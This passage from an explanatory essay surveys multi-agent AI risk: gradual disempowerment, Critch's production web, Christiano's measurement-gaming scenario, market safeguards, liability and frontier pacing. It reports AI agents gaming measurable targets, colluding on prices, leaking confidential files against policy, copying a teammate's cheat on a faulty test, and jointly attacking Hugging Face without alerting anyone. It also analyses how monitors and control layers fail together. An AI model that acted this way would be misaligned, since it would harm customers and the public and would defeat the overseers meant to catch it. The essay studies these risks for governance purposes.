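The loop multiplies the initial loss by about 3.6. If the product of the two links were 0.9, the multiplier would be 10, and at 0.95 it would be 20. If the product reached 1, people would lose at least as much influence in each round as in the one before, and nothing inside the loop would stop the losses until they had no influence left. Weakening just one link, from 0.8 to 0.4, would reduce the multiplier from 3.6 to about 1.6.

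Weak links between the economy and politics can become dangerous when culture is added. Suppose each of the three passes on 0.4 of any loss to each of the other two. With only the economy and politics, an economic loss of 10 would grow to 11.9. With all three, it would grow to 21.4, and the combined loss across the three would be 50. At 0.5, the combined loss would grow without limit, which someone who studied the domains in pairs would miss, because in any pair only 0.25 of a loss returns to the domain where it began.

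To apply the example to a real country, researchers would need to know how much influence people had lost at the start, how long each round takes and how strong the two links are. The first link is how much less a government responds to citizens when their share of tax revenue falls by a percentage point, and the second is how much its later decisions change their share of income and control over spending. In the two-domain example, almost three-quarters of the eventual loss happens within three rounds. That takes 15 years if each round lasts five years and 90 years if each lasts 30, which leaves much more time to respond.

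Kulveit and colleagues propose several useful statistics, including AI's share of the economy as a category separate from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the share of popular culture made by people, and the complexity of new laws. These would measure how far the process had gone in each domain, but not how strongly a change in one affects the others. To estimate those effects, economists might compare similar regions where AI replaced workers at different times and check whether policy changed afterwards. Without such estimates, the argument shows that a self-sustaining loop is possible, but we can't know whether real losses would fade out or continue.

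### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a more specific route to the same outcome. In Critch's story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that don't fall behind. Heavily automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing prefer to trade with one another because they close deals faster. One of them develops software that can also do engineering. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the staff, who receive generous retirement packages.

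Together these companies form a *production web* that can supply all its own needs. For a while people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has been harmed. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies do, and board members can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or merely keep it content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, no one can shut the facilities down because they are too well defended and too many people depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

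In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries boom, and the stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance. All the versions end the same way. Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where different people may lead at different times and the rest keep going if one wanders off.

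In the production web, competitors replace any company that slows down, so the process continues. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, argues that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do. Reforming or closing one company would therefore achieve little. Critch wants both AI systems that strongly oppose harming humanity and new rules that make competition less intense.

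Critch keeps competition strong and regulators weak in all three stories, so the fact that they end the same way doesn't show that the ending is hard to avoid. A fairer test would include a story in which the largest economies agree on common rules before the companies become indispensable.

Like the ten loyal agents, AIs that truly served their own companies' shareholders could still destroy the water those shareholders drink. Each company's shareholders receive all the profit from its factory but suffer only a tiny part of the pollution. Loyalty to owners would prevent the disaster only if the AIs could also negotiate and enforce an agreement among the companies.

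### Christiano's world of misleading measurements

The first of the two scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with a limitation of machine learning. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. It can find a way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not a way to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants.

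Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 600 of them. The police use an AI to reduce the reported number. Preventing a tenth of the burglaries would lower the count to 540. Making the report form so tedious that half the victims give up would lower it to 300 without preventing any. An AI that tries thousands of strategies is likely to find the second method. Christiano expects similar problems with company profits, investors' apparent wealth and laws that seem to help voters.

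For some time, people would notice such tricks and improve the measurements. As the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also learn from goals that were easy to measure. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. Christiano calls this scenario "going out with a whimper". In his second scenario, "going out with a bang", some AI systems learn to seek influence for themselves.

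The three accounts place the fault in different parts of the system:

| Account | Why people lose control | Do the AI systems have the wrong goals? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Not necessarily | Protecting human influence in several domains at once |
| Production web | Competition favours companies that leave people out | In part, since nobody fully understands the companies' objectives | Less intense competition, as well as better AI |
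| Christiano's first scenario | AI pursues measurable substitutes for what people want | Yes | AI that serves what people actually want |

All three could happen together, but an AI that understood and shared its users' aims would largely solve Christiano's problem and leave much of the other two unsolved.

### Would aligned AI warn its owners?

In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought published *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed criticism that he labelled very rough. He holds that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people rather than with AI. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. Truthful AI would warn them that they were about to lose control, and could help them strike a deal to prevent it. Davidson guesses that aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as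 likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that calling an AI "aligned" doesn't specify whom it is aligned to. An AI that belongs to a ministry or company will probably serve that institution, so a minister who asks it how to shrink the ministry may get little help. Presidents and chief executives also work under constraints they didn't choose, and one who refuses to hand decisions to AI may be replaced by someone willing to do so. But leaders who can see the danger have a strong personal motive to change their AI's purpose, and the defenders haven't described in much detail what would stop them.

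Truthful AI advisers also depend on people wanting the truth. Davidson himself describes a scenario in which few people do, and he found it more convincing than he had expected. About 20 companies in several rival blocs sell AI that doesn't seek power but isn't fully honest. Most people prefer AI that plays down long-term risks. They come to believe that it's fine for AI to spend a growing share of resources on its own aims, since this belief justifies what they already do. People who worry about the future deploy less AI, so they lose ground to those who don't worry. Davidson doubts that AI would stay only partly aligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and might well solve it.

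Davidson's criticism is persuasive about the people at the top. For everyone else, losing influence to a small group that owns the AI might not feel very different from losing it to the AI. The difference would affect the remedy, though, because people can still bargain with other people or overthrow them. Davidson also accepts that the argument identifies a new route to concentrated power, in which competition and cultural change gradually weaken everybody else without the elite having to plan a coup.

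He is also right that handing over decisions isn't always a loss. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate gets more of what they want. But unlike a patient, who can switch surgeons, a society that had forgotten how to make its own decisions might not be able to switch AI systems.

### Taxes and shares in place of wages

Davidson objects on economic grounds that income has to go to somebody. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50% and distribute the money. Humanity as a whole would stay rich, although a small share of people would own most of the wealth.

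Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning capital protects anyone's power during rapid change. They cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth but lost power to entrepreneurs. If an investor's wealth grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 30%, after ten years the investor is 63% richer but has 12% of their original share of the economy. Davidson replies that AI could invest on people's behalf and keep up. That would work for those who already have capital and can buy into the fastest-growing companies, as long as the state keeps protecting their property.

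Formal ownership can also outlast control. British tax officials still collect revenue in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends it. English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it, and Charles I was executed after losing a civil war. The example therefore doesn't show that owners would lose control without noticing.

Redistribution depends on a government that wants to redistribute. The usual test case is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income from resources such as oil and so depends less on its citizens' taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes passing a tax on AI before governments lose their reason to care about workers. The timing makes sense, since voters have more leverage now than they would after losing their jobs. But the article overstates the comparison with rentier states when it includes Saudi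 Arabia and Oman among those where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one.

So resource wealth doesn't determine the outcome, and the institutions a country has beforehand seem to matter a lot. The Gulf states also suggest that people could lose their political voice long before they lost their standard of living. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and officials, so they can't show what would happen to a government that needed none.

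### Is adoption too slow for this?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a general-purpose technology and expect its effects to be large but slow. In their account, a new method has to become a useful product, then users have to learn it, and then organisations and laws have to adapt. Better AI doesn't remove the delays at the later stages, and each stage gives people a chance to change course.

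Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguishes *deployment*, when people gain access to a tool, from *diffusion*, when they change how they work because of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. Surveys found that 11% of American doctors used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2023 and 12% in 2024. The gap Naam found in 2026 between AI's benchmark scores and its reliability on real work also supports their view.

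Other evidence now counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. In September 2025, they wrote that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and admitted that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if anyone achieved it. A year later, the research that OpenAI's agents were doing still fell short of recursive self-improvement, but "nowhere close" no longer describes the situation well.

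Slow adoption would be a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover, because gradual disempowerment does not require speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is unlike past technologies. Electricity took decades to spread through factories, but it never became a substitute for the people who managed them. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but whether they use it depends on whether they can agree to act. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that competition in law and scientific research can turn AI's productivity gains into an arms race with little benefit to society. If two opposing law firms each use AI to file ten times as many documents, neither is more likely to win, but a firm that stopped on its own would be at a disadvantage. This is a small-scale example of the mechanism Critch describes,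 and it can occur even while AI is still a normal technology.

### What happens if people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the work of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rely only on feedback that makes matters worse. In both, societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for and against them, and changed their course. People also react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval, which he calls a *social singularity*, before the AI arrives.

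This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance and explain why it might backfire. But he is right that they pay far more attention to how it could fail than to how it could succeed. In the toy example, opposition would change the sign of a link. Suppose each point of influence that people lose in the economy makes them angry enough to gain half a point in politics, and each point gained in politics wins back 0.8 points in the economy. The loop then reduces the initial 10-point economic loss to 10 / (1 + 0.4), or about 7 points, instead of increasing it to 36.

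The same link between the economy and politics might have opposite effects at different times. Early on, workers who fear for their jobs can still strike, which is expensive for their employers. Once AI has replaced them, a strike costs employers nothing, and workers have to act on their anger through elections or protests. Opposition can also differ between countries. If one country restricts AI and its rivals don't, Kulveit and colleagues expect the most powerful economies to end up where people have the least influence. Jedlička expects such differences to create more possible futures, some much better than a steady decline. Which of them is right depends partly on whether countries that protect human influence can stay rich and secure enough that others want to copy them.

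## What it would take to keep many systems under human control

A country that wanted to protect human influence would first have to decide what to control. If one system is likely to overtake everyone, the task is clear, though hard. The country would need to find the few developers that could build the system, test it before it becomes too powerful, and keep the ability to turn it off. With many systems and many owners, there is no single system or small group of developers to focus on.

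| | One dominant system | Many interacting systems |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to test | The system, before anyone relies on it | Each agent, and also the groups and markets that agents form |
| Whom to hold responsible | Its developer or owner | Developers, operators, users and marketplaces, in shares that are hard to establish |
| What people can switch off | The system, if it can't yet prevent this | One agent or one company's models, but not the whole network without stopping the services that depend on it |
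| Chances to correct a mistake | Perhaps one | Many, unless a failure spreads or people become too dependent to act |

Governments can already switch off part of the network. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down access to its newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). The models were off the market for twenty days (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). The shutdown worked because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. A government can't recall an open-weight model in the same way, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running it.

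Having many chances to correct mistakes is an advantage. After markets recovered from the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic limits on price swings in individual shares to prevent a repeat. But having more developers also means more chances of a failure that nobody survives. If each of 20 developers has an independent 1% chance a year of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one does so is about 18% a year.

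### Four layers of defence

In their work on patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues propose a four-layer framework for *defence in depth*, which combines imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses.

The first is *market design*, the rules under which agents deal with one another. Agents would pay for the harm they cause others. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant, for example, would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. Before accepting a risky job, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers would respond to signs of trouble in steps, from higher fees in one part of the market to a pause in all non-essential activity.

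The second layer, *baseline agent safety*, sets conditions for entering the market. An agent would have to resist manipulation, work inside its own restricted environment and stop when an authorised person told it to. It may already have passed parts of its task to other agents by then, so the market would also have to track and stop the delegated work.

Meeting these conditions costs money. Safety checks use computing power and time, so a careful agent may lose customers to a careless one, much as the cautious boats lost their catch in Bariach and Law's parable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more. They admit that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance, which would also make the certificates hard to price.

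The third layer is *monitoring and oversight*. Software would watch the whole market for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the problems agents can solve together or a small cluster of agents accumulating computing power. Trained people from several independent bodies could intervene, and detailed logs would help them work out how a failure began.

The fourth layer, *regulation*, comes from outside the market. It includes liability for harm, insurance premiums that rise with risk, limits on how much power any agent or owner can accumulate, and international standards so that no country is a safe haven for dangerous agents.

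Tomašev and colleagues think these layers would together be robust enough if their failures were "largely uncorrelated". If each layer fails 10% of the time, all four fail together in 0.01% of cases (0.1⁴) when the failures are independent, and in 10% of cases when they are fully correlated. Even a little correlation makes joint failure much more likely. If a shared cause disables all four layers in 1% of cases, and each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, all four fail together in just over 1% of cases, about 100 times as often as if they were independent.

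A single cause could weaken several layers at once. The traders, the overseer that judges their conduct and the software that monitors the market could all run on the same model. Bonds, reputations, insurance and liability all rely on an accurate record of who owns each agent, so a corrupted record would weaken both the first and fourth layers. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a powerful group, or a patchwork AGI, might capture the central infrastructure and disable the safeguards or turn them against others. The builders would therefore have to make the layers independent, for instance by using different models for trading and monitoring and by having someone other than the market operator keep the ownership record.

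The framework also assumes that agents operate in a governed market. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes agents on the open internet that each serve their own user and have no shared rules or way to settle disputes. Some common infrastructure does exist. *Positive Alignment* (2026) points out that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, governs Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. A shared protocol lets agents communicate, but it doesn't provide a way to punish an agent that cheats.

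### Institutional alignment

Developers commonly align a model by having people rate its answers and training it to produce highly rated ones. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose *institutional alignment*, in which agents behave well partly because of their roles and the rules attached to them. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them.

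An institution can change how its members behave without making them less selfish. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) explains that a property right makes theft less worthwhile than trade, even though people remain just as greedy. The same approach would be useful for AI because people could change an agent's incentives without knowing exactly what goals it acquired in training.

Two experiments tested whether rules of this kind work on language models, with different results. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing companies and chose how much of several products to sell. The agents could collude by dividing the products between them. With no rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. A written ban on collusion brought no reliable improvement. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% when a public rulebook listed penalties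 and software imposed them when market results showed evidence of coordination.

Written rules did much better in the experiment that Abdullah X (2026) describes in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*. An agent had a confidential file and could give the work to a specialist inside its organisation or a better one outside, but company policy forbade sending the file out without permission. Agents that had not been told the policy broke it in 46 of 384 trials. A brief version of the rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed version reduced it to zero. A software guard that checked each action against the original permission also prevented all violations. It blocked attempts in 51 trials, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task properly.

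Differences in how much the agents gained by breaking the rules may explain much of the contrast. In the second experiment, breaking the rule earned 10 points and asking for approval earned 9, so an obedient agent gave up only one point. In the first, obedient companies stood to lose profit round after round. Violations were also easier to identify in the second experiment, since a file either leaves the organisation or doesn't. Clear instructions may be enough when agents lose little by obeying them, but an economy of agents will contain many situations in which breaking the rules is very profitable.

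*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws seven principles from research on human institutions and applies them to science. One principle is that those who benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it. Agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them, so Törnberg suggests that an agent's operator should earn credits by reviewing and spend them to publish. This could encourage hasty reviews, so the reviews would need checking too. Törnberg treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes to test them by placing matched groups of agents under different rules.

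Institutions also have to be accountable to people. Hobbes thought a single sovereign would cure disorder, but Baronchelli expects AI agents to end up under several, with a few platforms each governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would rather divide the powers among institutions, as financial markets do. In the response to the 2010 flash crash, for example, one exchange paused trading, others cancelled trades, two regulators investigated, and a criminal court dealt with the London trader. None of these bodies could have done all four jobs. Baronchelli would judge any such system by whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put the harm right.

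When powers are divided among institutions, some risks can end up being no institution's responsibility. Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) describes Lincoln Booth's study of trading systems that each obey the law but together create risk for the whole market because they rely on the same models or signals. British and European law places duties on individual firms, and exchanges can respond once the effects appear, but the law does not clearly cover a crowd of systems that no firm could identify in advance. Someone would need explicit responsibility for the combined effect and access to information from all the firms.

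### Who answers for an agent?

Laws usually deal with individuals or organisations, as Franklin and Rachman (2026) note in *Q&A*, an interview with Christian List about group agency. A swarm of agents may be neither. Törnberg argues that responsibility must rest with the people or organisations that operate the agents, because an agent can be copied, replaced or reconfigured.

Someone harmed by an agent needs to know who operates it. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable digital identifier, which would have to be linked to a verified legal owner before the agent could enter the market. This would also apply to agents created by other agents. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* suggests a universal identification system similar to the addresses that identify computers on the internet.

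The ten loyal agents show why identity and liability need each other. Each agent's action leaves its owner 2 points better off and costs the other nine owners 9 points in total. If the owner always had to pay for that damage, the action would leave them 7 points worse off, and a loyal agent would not take it. If victims could identify the owner only with probability *q*, the owner's expected gain would be

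2 − 9*q*

The action stays profitable until *q* exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. Liability can therefore work even when many cases go unsolved, but not when almost all agents are anonymous. Better rules can solve this problem even if the agents care only about their owners, but making the agents more loyal can't.

In this example, each agent's share of the damage is easy to identify. Often it won't be, because an outcome may depend on hundreds of agents whose separate contributions were harmless. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole without dividing the blame among its employees. This would suit a stable group of agents with shared assets. It would work much less well for agents that meet once in a market, since they have no common funds to compensate anyone. Compulsory insurance could cover some of that compensation.

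The law in 2026 was far from having such a system. Forkast cites a Congressional Research Service report confirming that the United States had no federal guidance on AI agents. After the Hugging Face incident, members of Congress introduced several competing bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act of 3 September would require continuously updated inventories of agents, tamper-proof logs, and ways to trace autonomous systems to their developers, according to The AI Report. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) lists another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. In the European Union, transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August, but Forkast found no enforcement action aimed at agents' behaviour.

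Ordinary law still applies to the people and companies behind the agents, so they can be liable even without special rules. Inventories and logs would make it easier to find them, but wouldn't determine who pays when a hundred lawful agents cause a loss together.

### Should large swarms be illegal?

Davenport thinks large swarms of agents should be outlawed. He argues that people have to supervise agents to keep their behaviour good and their work accurate, and that no group of people can keep track of more than about ten agents. He doubts that agents can be trusted to monitor one another, and notes that the Google DeepMind researchers who hope for this regard it as an unsolved problem.

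A limit on the number of agents would be simple to state, but regulators would have to decide what counts as a swarm. A ban on teams would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend them to work together. A ban on running more than ten agents at once would shut down most large AI services. It would also not prevent some of the harm from interaction. The owners of the loyal agents start to lose when the fourth one arrives, and in a market each agent may belong to a different person.

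The losses from a ban depend on what swarms are good for. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) summarises an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that the main benefit of swarms is speed. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance, but half as many per agent, so it could finish in half the time. If Ord is right, a ban would mostly delay results. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest greater losses, since on some tasks teams reached scores that lone agents did not approach even with extra time. Ord also concludes that swarms may make an intelligence explosion more likely, so supporters of a slowdown might count the delay as a benefit.

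Another option is to limit what agents may do instead of how many there are. Luuk recommends restricting systems' permissions and access to dangerous knowledge. In one of Luuk's simulations of digital research, a highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster than an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries also required slow official authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times, because both agents had to wait for the same approvals. The size of the reduction depends on the length of the delay Luuk chose, but any required wait that agents can't shorten would reduce the speed advantage of greater intelligence.

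The time each review takes limits how many actions people can approve. If a company's 1,000 agents each request one decision an hour and a careful review takes three minutes, the company needs 50 people who do nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues expect the volume of requests to become unmanageable in some markets. Human approval is therefore most practical for a small number of consequential actions, such as large payments or changes to a power grid.

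### Can AI systems check one another?

If people can't watch every agent, other AI systems will have to do much of the watching. Evans and colleagues compare this to the American constitution, under which the branches of government check one another. A labour department's AI could examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and an AI working for the courts could examine the risk assessments that a government agency uses.

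The value of extra checkers depends on how different they are. If one checker catches 80% of problems, two independent ones catch 96%. But if shared training makes a tenth of all problems invisible to every checker, and each still catches 80% of the total, two checkers catch 89% and no number of them can catch more than 90%. Törnberg therefore regards agreement among agents that share a model as weak evidence. He would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record each judgement before the reviewers saw one another's.

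Using systems from several developers helps only in part. Baronchelli cites the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, which found that different language models often give similar answers. But one model in Vaid's experiments reported the faulty test instead of copying a teammate's cheat, so a team that included such a model might have at least one member that would report a problem.

Rivalry helps most when a checker gains by exposing another system and a third party can verify the accusation. Two companies bidding for the same contract have reason to find faults in each other's software, and a court can examine the evidence. Rivalry is much less useful when the rivals benefit from the same misconduct. The sellers that kept prices high in laboratory markets were competitors, and they punished price cuts, not overcharging. Customers paid the higher prices, so a useful checker would have to work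 for them or for a regulator.

To break up a cartel, competition authorities often reduce or cancel the fine of the first company that reports it, which gives each member a reason to betray the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention work by Idowu and others on adapting this and similar methods to AI agents. Rewarding betrayal should work better on agents with different owners than on copies that share a goal, because a copy has nothing to gain if the shared goal fails. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning, since investigators found no agent that tried to alert a person.

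Having many AI systems provides checks and balances only if somebody chooses checkers with different training and opposed interests, gives them access to the evidence, and makes sure that a person or institution acts on what they report.

### Slowing down with many developers

All of these institutions would take years to build, and AI may advance too quickly for them to be ready in time. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The statement had 1,171 signatories at first and later 1,386.

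Support for pacing then spread to the heads of AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Parekh reports that the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. However, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already disagreed, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to agree on a framework for pacing.

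On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough.

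One company may gain little by stopping alone, as the growth model used earlier for divided research illustrates. Suppose five equal developers share all their discoveries, and the speed of progress rises with the square root of their combined effort. If one stops all its research for 42 days, the others continue at 89% of the previous speed (√0.8), which delays the frontier by about four and a half days. Anthropic delayed only one training run, so the effect was plausibly even smaller. If all five developers stop, the frontier is delayed by the full 42 days, almost ten times as long as when one stops.

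Requiring a wait for every new model could add up to a longer delay. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and committed Anthropic to 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because companies would continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is six model generations away, in which case the waits themselves would total 12 weeks.

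Slowing down gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 59% with five developers and 12% with 20. Real decisions aren't independent. A company that can see its rivals keeping the agreement has less reason to break it, so inspection is valuable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

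There are still few frontier developers, even though they supply models to millions of agents, so a slowdown would have to begin in only a few places. Not all of these developers are American, and Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than a lead of that size would allow. He wants the United States to pause and then try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei considers a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might develop the technology first.

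Even if an agreement to slow training succeeded, companies could still run more copies of existing models, connect more agents to one another, give them more authority and build better orchestrators. To address the risks that come from interaction between agents, a slowdown would also have to cover deployment, which involves every business that uses agents as well as the few companies that train them.
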